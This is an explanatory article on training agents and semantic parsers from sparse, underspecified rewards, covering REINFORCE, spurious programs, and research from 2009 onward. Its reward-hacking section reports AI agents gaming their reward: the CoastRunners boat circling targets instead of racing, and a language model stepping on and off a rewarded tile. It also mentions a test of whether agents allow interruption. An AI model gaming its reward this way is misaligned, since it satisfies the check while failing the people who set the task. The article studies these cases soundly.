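# Learning to follow natural-language instructions from sparse and underspecified rewards

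## What the learner sees, does and is told

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, improves by trial and error. The agent acts, receives a numerical score called a reward, and adjusts itself so that behaviour that scored well becomes more likely. When the task is given as a sentence in ordinary language, such as a direction through a maze or a question about a table, the easiest reward to supply is a single mark at the end for whether the agent reached the goal or answered correctly, because nobody has to write out the correct sequence of actions for every sentence.

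This saving creates two problems. The reward is sparse, so an agent that begins by acting at random almost never earns it. The reward is also underspecified, so an agent can earn it without doing what the instruction said. *Learning to Generalize from Sparse and Underspecified Rewards* (Agarwal, Liang and colleagues, 2019) treats the two as a single learning problem. That problem goes back to systems from 2009, and it has returned with language models trained on whether their work passes an automatic check.

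### The set-up

The notation of Agarwal and colleagues fits most of these systems. The context, x, consists of the instruction and whatever the agent can perceive of its surroundings or of the data the instruction concerns. The agent responds with a trajectory, a, which is the whole sequence of its actions a₁, a₂, …, aₙ. A computer program also counts as a trajectory if the agent writes it one symbol at a time.

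The reward also depends on side information y, which the agent never receives. In a maze, y is the position of the goal, and for a question about a table, it is the correct answer. The reward R(a | x, y) is 1 if the trajectory a succeeds, given x and y, and 0 if it fails. The agent has to learn what words such as "left" and "most" mean from this reward alone.

The agent chooses actions using its policy, π, a model with adjustable parameters θ. Given the context and what has happened so far, the policy assigns a probability to each possible next action. Multiplying the probabilities of the actions in a trajectory gives π(a | x), the trajectory's probability. A trajectory sampled from the policy during training is called a rollout. After training, the agent is given new contexts and must choose a single trajectory for each, roughly the most probable one under its policy.

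A(x) is the set of all trajectories open to the agent in context x, and A⁺(x) is the subset with reward 1. A reward is sparse when A⁺(x) is a tiny part of A(x). It is underspecified when A⁺(x) also contains trajectories that do not carry out the instruction, which are called spurious trajectories. The two properties are independent. For example, a combination lock has a very sparse reward that is not underspecified, because only the right combination opens it.

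### Counting successes in a maze

Agarwal and colleagues illustrate the set-up with an agent that reads "Right Up Up Right" and must reach a goal in a grid. The agent is blind, so the text is its only context. The goal is two squares right and two squares up from the start.

Suppose the grid has no walls and the agent makes exactly four moves, each in one of four directions. There are 4⁴ = 256 possible sequences. The six with two Rights and two Ups all end at the goal, but only one of them follows the text. An agent moving at random therefore reaches the goal about once in 43 attempts, and five in six of those successes are spurious.

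For a twelve-word instruction with six moves right and six up, there are 4¹², or about 16.8 million, possible sequences. Of these, 924 reach the goal, but still only one follows the text. A random sequence therefore succeeds roughly 1 time in 18,000, which is some 400 times rarer than with the shorter instruction. A success is also much weaker evidence that the agent understood anything, because a random sequence that reaches the goal has only a 1 in 924 chance of being the one that follows the text, compared with 1 in 6 before.

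Allowing more moves makes the reward less sparse but more underspecified. If a random agent may take up to six moves on the four-word instruction, stopping when it arrives, its success rate doubles from 2.3% to 4.7%, but the share of its successes that follow the text halves to one in twelve.

These rates describe an agent that moves at random. A policy that already favours sensible moves will earn the reward far more often, so rewards become less sparse for the learner as it improves. Underspecification does not shrink in the same way, because the scoring rule gives 1 to a wrong sequence that reaches the goal, however good the policy has become.

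### How one score changes the policy

The standard way to learn from such a reward is to move the parameters θ in whatever direction raises the expected reward. For a single context the expected reward is

J(θ) = Σₐ π(a | x) R(a | x, y),

where the sum runs over all trajectories. Because R is either 0 or 1, J is simply the probability that the policy succeeds.

The direction of steepest increase is the gradient, ∇J. The scoring rule does not depend on θ, so only the probabilities change:

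∇J = Σₐ R(a | x, y) ∇π(a | x).

Adding up 16.8 million terms for every instruction is out of the question, and the sum has to take a form that samples can estimate. A rule of calculus supplies it. The gradient of a logarithm is ∇log π = ∇π / π, so ∇π can be replaced by π ∇log π:

∇J = Σₐ π(a | x) R(a | x, y) ∇log π(a | x).

This is an average over trajectories drawn from the policy itself. The agent can sample one rollout, multiply its reward by ∇log π(a | x), and have an estimate of the gradient that is correct on average. The probability of a trajectory is a product of the probabilities of its actions, and the logarithm of a product is a sum, which gives the update:

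θ ← θ + α (R − b) Σₜ ∇log π(aₜ | x, a₁, …, aₜ₋₁).

Here α is a small step size and b is a baseline, such as the average of recent rewards. The baseline must not depend on the actions just taken. Subtracting it doesn't change the average direction of the update, because the probabilities of all trajectories sum to 1 for any θ, so their gradients sum to 0. But it can make learning much faster.

Williams (1992) introduced this family of updates under the name REINFORCE in *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning*. He proved that the average step points along the gradient, but gave no guarantee about where the steps end up. He noted that one simple member of the family always moves towards the best action on average, but always has some chance of settling on an inferior one.

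The factor (R − b) multiplies the whole sum, so every action in the rollout has the same multiplier. One of the successful trajectories that Agarwal and colleagues list for "Right Up Up Right" is Left, Right, Right, Up, Up, Right. Its first two moves cancel out and the other four follow the instruction, but the update makes an opening Left more probable with the same multiplier as the moves that mattered. If b is 0, a failed rollout changes nothing, and on the twelve-word instruction a random agent would need about 18,000 rollouts on average before its first update. If b is above 0, the update after the failed rollout Right, Up, Up, Left penalizes the three correct moves with the same multiplier as the one mistake.

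Williams described the method as "spreading credit or blame uniformly over all past times" and reported that it was especially slow. A common refinement is to ignore rewards that arrived before an action when assigning credit to that action. The proof is in OpenAI's *Extra Material*, a supplement to its tutorial on reinforcement learning. The refinement doesn't help when there is a single reward at the end, because that reward comes after every action.

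### Credit is a separate problem from meaning

Credit assignment is the problem of working out how much each step contributed to the outcome. *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Pignatelli, Ferret and colleagues, 2023) defines it as learning the influence of an action on an outcome from finite experience. It gives the example of a small decision problem in which the first action settles the result and later actions make no difference. REINFORCE would still credit the later actions whenever the result was good.

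The method still works because it averages over many rollouts. In the open maze with up to six moves, a random agent reaches the goal 8.4% of the time if it starts with Right, but only 1.0% of the time if it starts with Left. Right therefore earns more reward on average, and the agent learns to prefer it to the wasted move. Better methods of credit assignment, which became an active research topic for language models between 2024 and 2026, are meant to achieve this with fewer samples.

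No amount of averaging can settle whether the agent should start with Right or Up, though. The text says Right, but because the grid is symmetrical, an agent that starts with Up also succeeds 8.4% of the time. Agarwal and colleagues also list the trajectory Up, Right, Right, Up among the successes. Each move brings the agent one square closer to the goal, so a perfect method of assigning credit would give all four moves full credit for the reward, even though all four contradict the instruction.

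This can do a lot of damage in a single update. Suppose a policy stores one adjustable number for each direction at each of the four steps, converts the numbers to probabilities with a softmax (exponentiate, then divide by the total), and starts with all directions equal. Its first success is Up, Right, Right, Up. One update with α = 1 and b = 0 raises the probability of that sequence from 0.4% to 5.1%, so the agent is much more likely to earn the reward. The same update lowers the probability of Right, Up, Up, Right, the sequence the text describes, from 0.4% to 0.09%, which makes the agent about four times less likely to follow the instruction.

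Learning from these rewards poses three separate difficulties. The agent has to explore until it finds a success, it has to divide the credit for that success among its steps, and something has to distinguish purposeful successes from accidental ones. Progress on the first two may not help with the third, and can make it worse by reinforcing the wrong sequence sooner.

### When the accident stops paying

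A spurious trajectory is not penalized in the maze where it arose, but an agent that learns from it can fail in the next maze. The experimental mazes of Agarwal and colleagues contain deadly traps, and the instruction describes a safe route past them, so an agent that only follows the general direction can die on the way.

In a smaller example, four habits would all earn the reward for "Right Up Up Right" on the open grid: following the words in order, making all the Right moves first, making all the Up moves first, and swapping the two words, so that "Right" produces Up and "Up" produces Right. A second maze has the instruction "Up Right Up Right" and a trap on the square immediately to the right of the start. A third maze is open, like the first, and has the instruction "Right Right Right Up".

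| Habit | "Right Up Up Right", open | "Up Right Up Right", trap to the right of the start | "Right Right Right Up", open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words in order | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| All Rights, then all Ups | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| All Ups, then all Rights | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Words exchanged | 1 | 0 | 0 |

An agent that goes right first and an agent that swaps the words both hit the trap on their first move. The third maze doesn't need a trap to expose the swap, because the swapped words lead one square right and three up. But none of the three mazes exposes an agent that always goes up first. That would take an instruction that begins with Right and a trap directly above the start.

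Adding the trap also makes successes rarer. Of the 256 four-move sequences, only three now reach the goal alive, down from six, and one of those three follows the text. A success is therefore stronger evidence that the learner followed the text, since one in three successes does so, up from one in six. Any check that rules out spurious successes and keeps the correct ones makes the reward sparser.

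### A question with three right programs

The same thing happens when the agent writes a program. Semantic parsing is the task of turning a sentence into a program that a computer can run. In the version Agarwal and colleagues study, the agent trains only on questions and answers, with no example programs. In their example, the agent is given an Olympic medal table of seven nations and asked which nation won the most silver medals. The top three nations are listed below; the other four have 2 golds each and at most 4 silvers.

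| Nation | Silver | Gold | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| USA | 12 | 10 | 1 |
| GBR | 4 | 9 | 2 |
| CHN | 11 | 8 | 3 |

The context x is the question with the table, and the side information y is the answer, "USA". One program finds the row with the largest number under Silver and returns its nation. Another does the same with Gold. A third finds the row with the smallest Rank. All three return "USA" and earn a reward of 1, but only the first is a correct interpretation of the question. If China had won 13 silver medals, the first program would have returned "CHN" and the other two would have been wrong.

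Nations that win many golds tend to win many silvers, so the Gold program will be right on many medal tables. When a table ranks nations by gold, the Gold and Rank programs always give the same answer, so more tables of that kind won't help the learner distinguish them.

Trained models can produce a wrong program that gives the right answer. Agarwal and colleagues show a program for the question "What tree is the most dense in India?" that ignores India and picks the densest tree in the table, which happened to be Indian. For a question about languages with at least 20,000 speakers, another program counted those with more than 20,000, and no language in the table had exactly 20,000. Both programs were marked correct on test questions, so the reported accuracy of such systems includes some answers that are right by luck.

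### Accident and exploitation

Reward hacking is behaviour that earns the reward by exploiting a gap between what the check measures and what someone asked for. Agarwal and Norouzi (2019), in a plain-language account of the work under the same title, warn that underspecified rewards can lead to it. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes the best-known case, an agent trained on the boat-racing video game CoastRunners, which awards points for hitting targets along the course, not for progress around it. The agent found a lagoon where it could circle and knock over three targets each time they reappeared. It scored on average 20 percent more than human players without finishing the race.

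Circling gets the same high score on every run of the boat race, because the gap is in the scoring rule. The Gold program is rewarded only when the same nation happens to lead both columns, so testing it on new tables with the same scoring rule will reveal its error. Accidental success tends to show up as poor generalisation, but reward hacking may not show up in the score at all, so someone has to look at what the agent did.

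The distinction is less clear when a coincidence reliably earns the reward. Going up first in the maze began as luck, but it earns the reward every time on open grids, so training will strengthen it. In *Specification gaming*, Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) define specification gaming as behaviour that satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome, which covers both the boat and the habit of going up first. They place such behaviour on a spectrum with welcome surprises, such as a famous unconventional move by the Go program AlphaGo, and acknowledge that there is no objective way to tell the two apart. In *AI Finds A Way*, Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026) sort their cases into agents that game a training signal and agents that break the intended constraints of their environment, but also describe these categories as overlapping.

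The maze reward is hackable under the formal definition in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse et al., 2022). The definition compares a proxy reward, which the agent optimises, with the true reward, which the designer wants. A proxy is unhackable if raising its expected value can never lower the expected true reward. Suppose the maze reward is the proxy and the true reward is 1 only for following the text. A policy that follows the text half the time and otherwise misses the goal scores 0.5 on both. Switching to a policy that always plays Up, Right, Right, Up raises the proxy score to 1 but lowers the true score to 0. Skalse et al. show that hackability is the normal case. Across all possible randomised policies, two rewards that rank policies differently can be unhackable only if one of them is constant.

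*Correlated Proxies* (2024) instead starts with a proxy that correlates with the true reward under some base policy. It defines reward hacking as optimising for that proxy and getting a policy that earns less true reward than the base policy. If the base policy moves at random, the two maze rewards have a correlation of about 0.4, and the agent follows the text once in 256 attempts. An agent that has settled on Up, Right, Right, Up never follows the text, so it is reward hacking under this definition. Neither definition depends on how the policy acquired its behaviour, so a policy that training has built around a lucky rollout counts as reward hacking under both, even though the rollout itself was an accident.

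Experiments with language models show how hard the judgement can be in practice. In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) tested models on small text-based grid tasks with an observed reward and a hidden score for what the designers wanted. The prompts described neither the goal nor the reward. In a boat race, GPT-5-mini repeatedly stepped on and off a single rewarded tile, which Çağatan and Zhao classify as reward hacking. But it averaged only 9.4 points of observed reward, while Qwen3-235B-Thinking averaged 24.1 by completing laps as intended. Since GPT-5-mini's behaviour earned less than completing laps, it looks more like a bad habit than reward hacking.

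In another task, the hidden score measured whether the agent let itself be interrupted. Qwen3-235B-Thinking scored near the maximum, but its trajectories show that it mistook the interruption tile for an object to collect and walked into it.

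## The first systems trained on reward, 2009 to 2013

Before 2009, programs that carried out written instructions relied on people to link words to actions. Terry Winograd's 1972 program used hand-written rules to follow commands about a small world of blocks. Later systems learned from instructions that people had annotated with the correct actions. Branavan (2012), in *Grounding Linguistic Analysis in Control Applications*, argues that such systems didn't scale because they needed these rules or annotations.

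In *Reinforcement Learning for Mapping Instructions to Actions* (2009), Branavan, Chen and colleagues trained an agent with a reward instead of annotations. The agent carried out the instructions as it interpreted them, and a program scored the result. They tried this on 128 Microsoft help articles for Windows 2000 and 50 tutorials for Crossblock, an online puzzle game.

### How the agent chose its actions

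The agent's state consists of the environment (in Windows, the objects on the screen with their labels and positions), the document, the current sentence's number, and the words of that sentence it has already used. To act, the agent picks a run of unused words, a command such as left-click or type, and an object to apply the command to. It can also assign words to a null command if they don't describe any action.

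One sentence in the Windows articles is "click Run, and press OK after typing secpol.msc in the open box". The correct order is to click Run, type secpol.msc and then click OK, which reverses the last two actions in the text. The agent can follow this order because it may take words from anywhere in the current sentence.

The policy is log-linear. It describes each possible action a in state s by a list of features φ(s, a), gives each feature a weight in θ, and turns the weighted sums into probabilities:

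π(a | s) = exp(θ · φ(s, a)) / Σₐ′ exp(θ · φ(s, a′)).

The Windows version has 4,438 features. Many are 1 when a particular word occurs with a particular command, such as "click" with left-click, and 0 otherwise. Another measures how closely a word's spelling matches an object's label, so the agent doesn't need to learn separately that "Run" refers to the menu item called Run.

The agent learns by REINFORCE without a baseline, from one rollout per document at a time. For a log-linear policy, the update is

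θ ← θ + R Σₜ [φ(sₜ, aₜ) − Σₐ′ π(a′ | sₜ) φ(sₜ, a′)].

The bracket contains the features of the chosen action minus the probability-weighted average of the features of all available actions. Suppose the agent pairs "click" with left-click once in a document, at a point where the policy gave such pairings a total probability of 0.3. If the reward for the document is 0.5, the weight on that pairing rises by 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.35. If the reward is −1, the weight falls by 0.7. Because the reward for failure is −1 rather than 0, the agent learns from failures even before its first success.

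Rollouts in Windows were slow, so Branavan and colleagues reused each one in two ways. They repeated the update on the part of the rollout from each step to the end, using only the reward for that part. They also applied the update to other ways of dividing up the words that would have led to the same commands, weighting each by its probability under the policy.

### Two reward functions

The obvious reward in Windows is for completing the task, such as deleting the folder the article is about, but Branavan and colleagues judged completion too hard to verify automatically. Such a reward would also have been very sparse, because the agent had about 27 choices per action on average, so an article that takes ten actions allows roughly 200 trillion sequences.

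They rewarded a sign of progress instead. If the agent has followed the instructions correctly so far, the next sentence should mention something that is now on the screen. If no word in that sentence resembles the label of any visible object, the agent has probably made a mistake earlier. Branavan's thesis gives the formula. For a document with sentences u₁ to uₗ, the reward is the sum of r(uᵢ, uᵢ₊₁) from i = 1 to l − 1, where

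- r(uᵢ, uᵢ₊₁) = (w / L) × (1 − n / L) if at least one word of uᵢ₊₁ matches an object on the screen,
- r(uᵢ, uᵢ₊₁) = −1 if none does.

L is the number of words in sentence uᵢ, w is the number of those words that the agent attached to real commands, and n is the number of commands it executed. The reward therefore increases as the agent uses more of the words and decreases as it executes more commands.

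The sentence about secpol.msc has twelve words. An agent that attaches nine of them to three commands receives a reward of 9/12 × 9/12 = 0.56 if the next sentence has a match. An agent that uses only "click Run" and then stops receives 2/12 × 11/12 = 0.15.

The formula does not depend on which objects the agent clicked, though. Three wrong clicks that use nine words also earn 0.56 if a word in the next sentence happens to match a label. Branavan and colleagues acknowledge that such false matches occur. Many Windows programs have a Tools menu, for example, so an agent that opens the wrong program may still find a match for "tools".

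The check also misses mistakes that don't change what is visible. One article includes an instruction to clear a checkbox, and an agent that skips this step may still see every label mentioned in the next sentence. Since the sum stops at the second-to-last sentence, the agent's actions on the final sentence don't affect the reward, and it can learn to handle final sentences only from similar wording elsewhere.

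The reward can also penalize correct work, because a sentence that only explains something may not match anything on the screen, and the agent would then lose a point. This reward is much less sparse than a test of task completion, but more underspecified.

Crossblock, a puzzle game, allowed a direct test of success. The player clears a grid of squares by drawing straight lines, each of which must cross a set number of squares. A typical tutorial phrase is "the bottom four from the second column from the left". The agent receives a reward of −1 if it reaches a position from which it can't finish the puzzle. If it solves the puzzle, it receives a positive reward proportional to the share of the tutorial's words that it matched to moves.

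### How close reward came to annotation

Branavan and colleagues trained on 70 Windows articles and tested on 40 others. For comparison, they trained the same model with a reward of 1 for reproducing an annotated action sequence and 0 otherwise, which makes the expected reward equal to the probability of the annotated sequence. They also trained a mixed version, with annotations for 20 of the 70 articles and the screen-matching reward for the other 50. All the scores below measure agreement with human-written action sequences, so false matches on the screen don't inflate them.

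| Training signal | Windows: actions | Windows: sentences | Windows: whole articles | Crossblock: actions | Crossblock: whole tutorials |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (random choices) | 0.128 | 0.101 | 0.000 | 0.081 | 0.111 |
| None (always left-click the next object named) | 0.287 | 0.197 | 0.100 | – | – |
| Environment reward only | 0.647 | 0.590 | 0.375 | 0.428 | 0.453 |
| Part annotated (20 of 70 articles, 10 of 40 tutorials) | 0.723 | 0.702 | 0.475 | 0.575 | 0.523 |
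| All annotated | 0.756 | 0.714 | 0.525 | 0.632 | 0.630 |

With no annotated training examples, the agent got 64.7% of Windows actions right, against 75.6% with full annotation. It got 37.5% of whole articles right (15 of the 40 test articles), against 52.5% (21 of 40) with full annotation. Whole articles are harder because one wrong click can make every later action wrong.

Annotating 20 articles closed about 70% of the gap in action accuracy, but the system got only four more whole articles right out of 40, which was not a statistically significant improvement.

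The annotations had a larger effect on whether the agent linked words to the right actions. The agent trained only on the environment reward linked 81.9% of words to the right action in the Windows articles it carried out correctly. With 20 annotated articles, this rose to 98.9%. In Crossblock the figures were 68.6% and 85.0%. So the agent often misread part of the text even when every action was correct. The reward encouraged this, because the agent earned the same bonus for a word whichever command it linked the word to.

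### Solving puzzles without reading

The goal of every Crossblock puzzle is to empty the grid, and an agent can pursue it without the tutorial. To measure how much the text helped, Branavan and colleagues trained a version of the agent without text features. It solved 34% of the puzzles.

They took this as evidence that the instructions help considerably, since the full agent scored 45.3%. That score is the share of tutorials the agent followed exactly, whereas the 34% is the share of puzzles solved by any route. The full agent may have solved more puzzles in ways the tutorials didn't describe, so reading probably helped by more than the 11-point difference.

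But the result also means that about a third of the puzzles can be solved without understanding any of the tutorial, so solving one is weak evidence that an agent has understood it. The reward for solving a puzzle can also reinforce a misreading, such as pairing the word "row" with a vertical line.

In Windows, the task is described only in the article, so an agent that ignored the article would be unlikely to complete the task. But the reward did not test whether the agent completed the task, and Branavan and colleagues did not measure how much reward an agent could earn without reading.

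### Missing steps and reference routes

Many help articles leave out steps, such as some of the clicks needed to "open control panel". Branavan, Zettlemoyer and Barzilay, in *Reading Between the Lines* (2010), had the agent record during training what each command did, so that it could favour commands that led towards screens it had seen before. According to Branavan's thesis, the agent then interpreted 62% of such instructions correctly, compared with 2% without the record.

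The same model scored lower, at 49%, when trained on annotated sequences. According to Branavan, an agent trained on correct sequences explores less, so its record covers less of the system. On articles that spell out every step, both versions got 79.3% of actions right, but the version trained on annotated sequences completed 65.0% of whole articles, compared with 51.7% for the other.

In *Learning to Follow Navigational Directions*, Vogel and Jurafsky (2010) trained an agent with a more informative reward, using recorded conversations in which one person describes a route across a map to another. The agent moved from landmark to landmark and received a score after every move. It earned credit for going to the next landmark on the reference route, passing it on the correct side, and choosing a landmark the speaker had just named. Scoring every move removes most of the sparsity, but someone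 has to supply a correct route for every conversation.

The learning algorithm also mattered. A method that estimates the future reward of each possible move scored 48.2 out of 100 for visiting landmarks in the right order, on a measure that combines precision and recall. Branavan and colleagues' policy-gradient method scored 36.4 with the same reward, and always going to the nearest landmark scored 32.2.

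### Checking the actions but not the meaning

Artzi and Zettlemoyer (2013), in *Weakly Supervised Learning of Semantic Parsers for Mapping Instructions to Actions*, applied the idea to semantic parsing. Their agent moves through a virtual building by turning left, turning right or stepping forward. It first translates each instruction into a logical form, which is a formula that a program can execute. For "move forward twice to the chair", the formula is

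λa. move(a) ∧ dir(a, forward) ∧ len(a, 2) ∧ to(a, ιx. chair(x)).

It describes an action a that is a move, goes forward, has length two and ends at the chair.

Earlier parsers of this type usually learned from sentences paired with their correct formulas. Artzi and Zettlemoyer instead gave each training instruction a validation function, which takes a sequence of actions and returns 1 if the sequence is acceptable and 0 otherwise. They tried one version that accepted only the exact sequence of actions in a human demonstration, and another that accepted any sequence that ended in the right place, facing the right way.

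Neither version checks the formula itself. If the chair is two steps ahead, "move to the chair", "move forward twice" and the full formula all produce the same two steps, so both validation functions return 1 for all three. A parser that learned to ignore "to the chair" would fail later on instructions that don't give a distance. Given only "move", the system chooses the shortest sequence, so the agent would take one step and stop. The final-state version also accepts detours that end in the right position.

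The parser needed some annotation to get started, so Artzi and Zettlemoyer wrote 141 dictionary entries for 12 sets of instructions, linking words to pieces of formulas. For each training instruction, the parser then proposed new entries, generated candidate formulas and executed them. It kept the new entries used in the highest-scoring formulas that passed validation, then adjusted its weights so that those formulas scored higher than the ones that failed.

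The parser compared many candidate parses of the same instruction, while the Windows agent sampled one rollout at a time. But when several parses passed, the parser favoured the one it already scored highest, which could be a misreading.

On a cleaned-up set of test instructions, the parser trained on final states executed 77.6% of single sentences correctly. Artzi and Zettlemoyer also wrote out the correct formulas for 105 sentences, and the parser produced exactly the right one for only 44% of them. They attribute the gap to the complexity of the formulas and to redundancy in the instructions, as when "twice" and "to the chair" both determine where to stop. Because they required an exact match, some of the mismatches are harmless.

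Training on full demonstrations instead of final states raised execution accuracy by one percentage point, to 78.6%, and the share of correct formulas by seven points, to 51%. The gain in correct formulas is uncertain because the final-state figure had a standard deviation of six points across five training runs. If the gain is real, the parser learned more about what the sentences meant when training checked the whole route, and most of that improvement would not have shown up in a test of where the agent ended up.

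## Programs that are right by accident, from 2010

Researchers have studied accidental success most closely in semantic parsers that answer questions about data. The trajectory here is a program, and the reward depends on its denotation, the result of executing it. A program always gives the same result on the same data, and researchers can list the programs that earn the reward, count them, and run each one again on different data. That would have been impractical with Branavan's Windows agent, because its rollouts were slow.

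### Learning from answers

In *Driving Semantic Parsing from the World's Response* (2010), Clarke, Goldwasser and colleagues trained a parser on 250 questions about US geography with no example programs. For "What is the largest state that borders Texas?", the correct program is largest(state(next_to(const(texas)))). A feedback function ran the parser's program and returned +1 if the answer was New Mexico and −1 otherwise. When a program earned +1, the better of their two algorithms stored it as the right one for that question and trained the parser to score it above every alternative.

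The parser answered 73.2% of 250 new questions correctly, compared with 80.4% for the same model trained on annotated programs. But if a wrong program happened to return the right answer, such as New Mexico, the parser learned to prefer it to the correct program, because the algorithm had no safeguard against accidental matches.

Liang, Jordan and Klein (2011), in *Learning Dependency-Based Compositional Semantics*, avoided committing to one program per question. They raised the total probability of all programs z that return the right answer y:

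log p(y | x) = log Σ p(z | x), summing over every z whose denotation is y.

This objective is called maximum marginal likelihood. The sum includes spurious programs in the same way as correct ones, and in 2017 researchers began studying, as a separate question, how training divides the probability among them.

Liang, Jordan and Klein ran into the problem in a set of 640 questions about job postings. Nearly half of the questions had an empty answer because no job in the database matched, so any program that found nothing was right on them. They replaced the database with 100 invented jobs and gave each job each possible property with probability 0.8. Two programs that test unrelated properties, such as "at IBM" and "uses Java", then agree on a given job with probability 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. They agree on all 100 jobs with probability 0.68¹⁰⁰, or about 1 in 56 quadrillion. Replacing the database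 took little work only because the questions already came with annotated programs, which could supply the right answers on the new one.

### Questions about Wikipedia tables

*Compositional Semantic Parsing on Semi-Structured Tables* (Pasupat and Liang, 2015) introduced a harder task, WikiTableQuestions. Crowd workers wrote trivia questions about Wikipedia tables, and other workers answered them. Pasupat and Liang kept the answers that at least two workers agreed on, which left 22,033 questions on 2,108 tables. The test tables do not appear in training, so the parser must handle column headings it has never seen.

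The parser generated at least one program that returned the right answer for 76.7% of development questions. Pasupat and Liang tried to write the correct program by hand for 200 questions, and the parser generated that program for only 53.5% of them. The difference suggests that for up to 23% of questions, the parser could earn its reward only by accident. Small numbers are especially easy to reach by luck, since the parser can get an answer like 2 by counting rows that share some irrelevant property.

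In another experiment, Pasupat and Liang allowed operations such as counting only when the question contained a trigger word such as "many" or "total". The share of questions with at least one successful program fell from 76.7% to 59.4%, but the parser's accuracy stayed at 37%. They explain that the restriction mainly removed programs that were wrong anyway.

Accuracy on the task has more than doubled since then. *Rethinking Table Pruning in TableQA* (2026) reports 79.4% for a system that first cuts each table down to the relevant cells.

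### Finding every program that works

Measuring how often programs are right by accident requires listing all the programs that return the right answer, which is hard because the number of possible programs grows exponentially with their size. *Inferring Logical Forms From Denotations* (Pasupat and Liang, 2016) presents a way to do it. Its example is the question "Where did the last 1st place finish occur?", whose answer is Thailand.

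| Year | Event | Time | Position | Venue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 | 400m | 47.12 | 2nd | Hungary |
| 2003 | 400m | 46.69 | 1st | Finland |
| 2005 | 400m | 46.62 | 11th | Germany |
| 2007 | relay | 182.05 | 1st | Thailand |
| 2008 | relay | 180.32 | 7th | China |

The method, dynamic programming on denotations, relies on many programs having the same denotation, or result. "The last row with position 1st" and "the first relay row" both select the 2007 row. A larger program that looks up the venue of that row gets Thailand whichever way it found the row. The search can therefore store partial programs together if they have the same type, size and denotation, and do the next step once for the whole group.

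The search first builds groups of programs up to a fixed program size, keeps one representative program in each, and records which groups combine to give Thailand. In a second pass, it returns only to the groups that lead to Thailand and fills them with all their programs. The first pass creates about 153,000 groups per question on average, and the second uses about 2,000. The search finds every successful program that the rules can build within the size limit. Its results included the handwritten program for 76% of 300 questions, compared with 53.7% for a beam search, which keeps only the most promising partial programs at each step.

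The complete list also shows that a single right answer is weak evidence that a program is correct. An average of about 25,000 programs per question returned the right answer, but an average of only about 3,000 were correct, and most of those were different ways of computing the same thing. By these figures, roughly seven in eight successful programs were spurious. The ratio is approximate because the two averages come from different sets of questions and the number of correct programs varied enormously.

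### Changing one row

Four of the programs that return Thailand are easy to check by hand:

- **Last win:** among the rows with position 1st, take the last one.
- **Slowest win:** among the rows with position 1st, take the one with the largest time.
- **Previous year:** subtract one from the year in the last row, and find the row with that year.
- **First relay:** take the first row whose event is a relay.

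Each program then returns the venue of the row it found. Only "last win" matches the question. One edit to the table changes the time in Finland from 46.69 to 190.00. Another, made to the original table, changes the position in China from 7th to 1st.

| Program | Original table | Finland's time raised | China's position changed to 1st |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last win | Thailand | Thailand | China |
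| Slowest win | Thailand | **Finland** | **Thailand** |
| Previous year | Thailand | Thailand | **Thailand** |
| First relay | Thailand | Thailand | **Thailand** |

The bold entries are wrong. Raising Finland's time exposes one spurious program, and changing China's position exposes all three. The second edit is more useful because it changes the right answer, but that also means someone has to work out the new one.

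### Choosing five tables out of thirty

Pasupat and Liang generated such edits automatically. For each question, they made 30 altered tables, which they called fictitious worlds, by redrawing the cells of each column from the original values. They kept sorted columns sorted and made sure that anything the question mentioned remained in the table.

Pasupat and Liang then ran all the successful programs on the 30 tables and grouped those that gave identical results on every one. "Previous year" and "first relay" would be in the same group if the two edits above were the only altered tables. The 25,000 programs fell into an average of 1,237 groups. When they repeated this with 300 tables, only 5% of programs split off from their original groups, so 30 tables were enough to reveal most of the differences.

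Some differences can never show up this way. Because a sorted Year column stays sorted, "the last row with position 1st" and "the latest year with position 1st" always give the same answer, but they would give different answers on a table that lists the newest results first.

Nobody has to label all 30 tables. Pasupat and Liang chose the five whose answers would reveal most about which group was correct. If Q is the number of groups, and the answers to a set of tables would divide them into clusters of sizes F₁, F₂, …, the remaining uncertainty is

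H = (1 / Q) Σₜ Fₜ log Fₜ.

With eight groups, the uncertainty starts at log₂ 8 = 3 bits. A table on which seven groups agree and one differs leaves 2.46 bits on average, while a table that divides the groups into four pairs leaves 1 bit. If each table produced five different results, five tables could distinguish up to 5⁵ = 3,125 groups.

To test their choice of tables, Pasupat and Liang used the answers from their handwritten programs as perfect labels. Five chosen tables ruled out 98.3% of spurious programs and left a single group of programs for 32.7% of questions, compared with 22.6% for five random tables.

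Crowd workers' answers were less reliable. Some workers made mistakes, and some altered tables made little sense, such as those in which people died before they were born. The answers eliminated every program for 11.3% of questions, and for another 9% they eliminated the correct group but left others. For the remaining four-fifths of questions, they ruled out 92.1% of spurious programs, the figure in Pasupat and Liang's abstract. When Pasupat and Liang allowed each program one disagreement with the workers' answers, the share of questions that lost every program fell to 3%, but the answers ruled out only 78% of spurious programs.

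Removing spurious programs greatly helped training, but researchers discovered this only by chance. In 2017, Krishnamurthy, Dasigi and Gardner published a parser that was much more accurate on WikiTableQuestions than earlier ones, and they credited its design. In *It was the training data pruning too!*, Mudrakarta, Taly and colleagues (2018) noticed that the parser produced surprisingly few spurious programs. They learned from Pasupat that its training programs had already been through the fictitious-table filter. When they retrained the parser on the unfiltered programs, its accuracy fell from 43.3% to 36.3%. The best earlier single model had scored 34.8%. They did not retune the parser for the unfiltered data, but they did not expect retuning to make up the loss.

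### Four images for each sentence

Luck is even more of a problem when the answer is either true or false. In the Cornell Natural Language for Visual Reasoning corpus (NLVR), a parser reads a sentence such as "There is a box with 2 triangles of same color nearly touching each other" and decides whether it is true of an image. A program that ignores the sentence has about an even chance of being right.

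Suhr, Lewis and colleagues (2017), in *A Corpus of Natural Language for Visual Reasoning*, collected sentences in a way that makes it easier to detect programs that are right by accident. They showed each writer four images and asked for one sentence that was true of A and B but false of C and D. They made C by shuffling A's objects between its boxes, and made D from B in the same way. A program that only checks whether the image contains a black triangle therefore gives the same result for A and C, and must be wrong about one of them.

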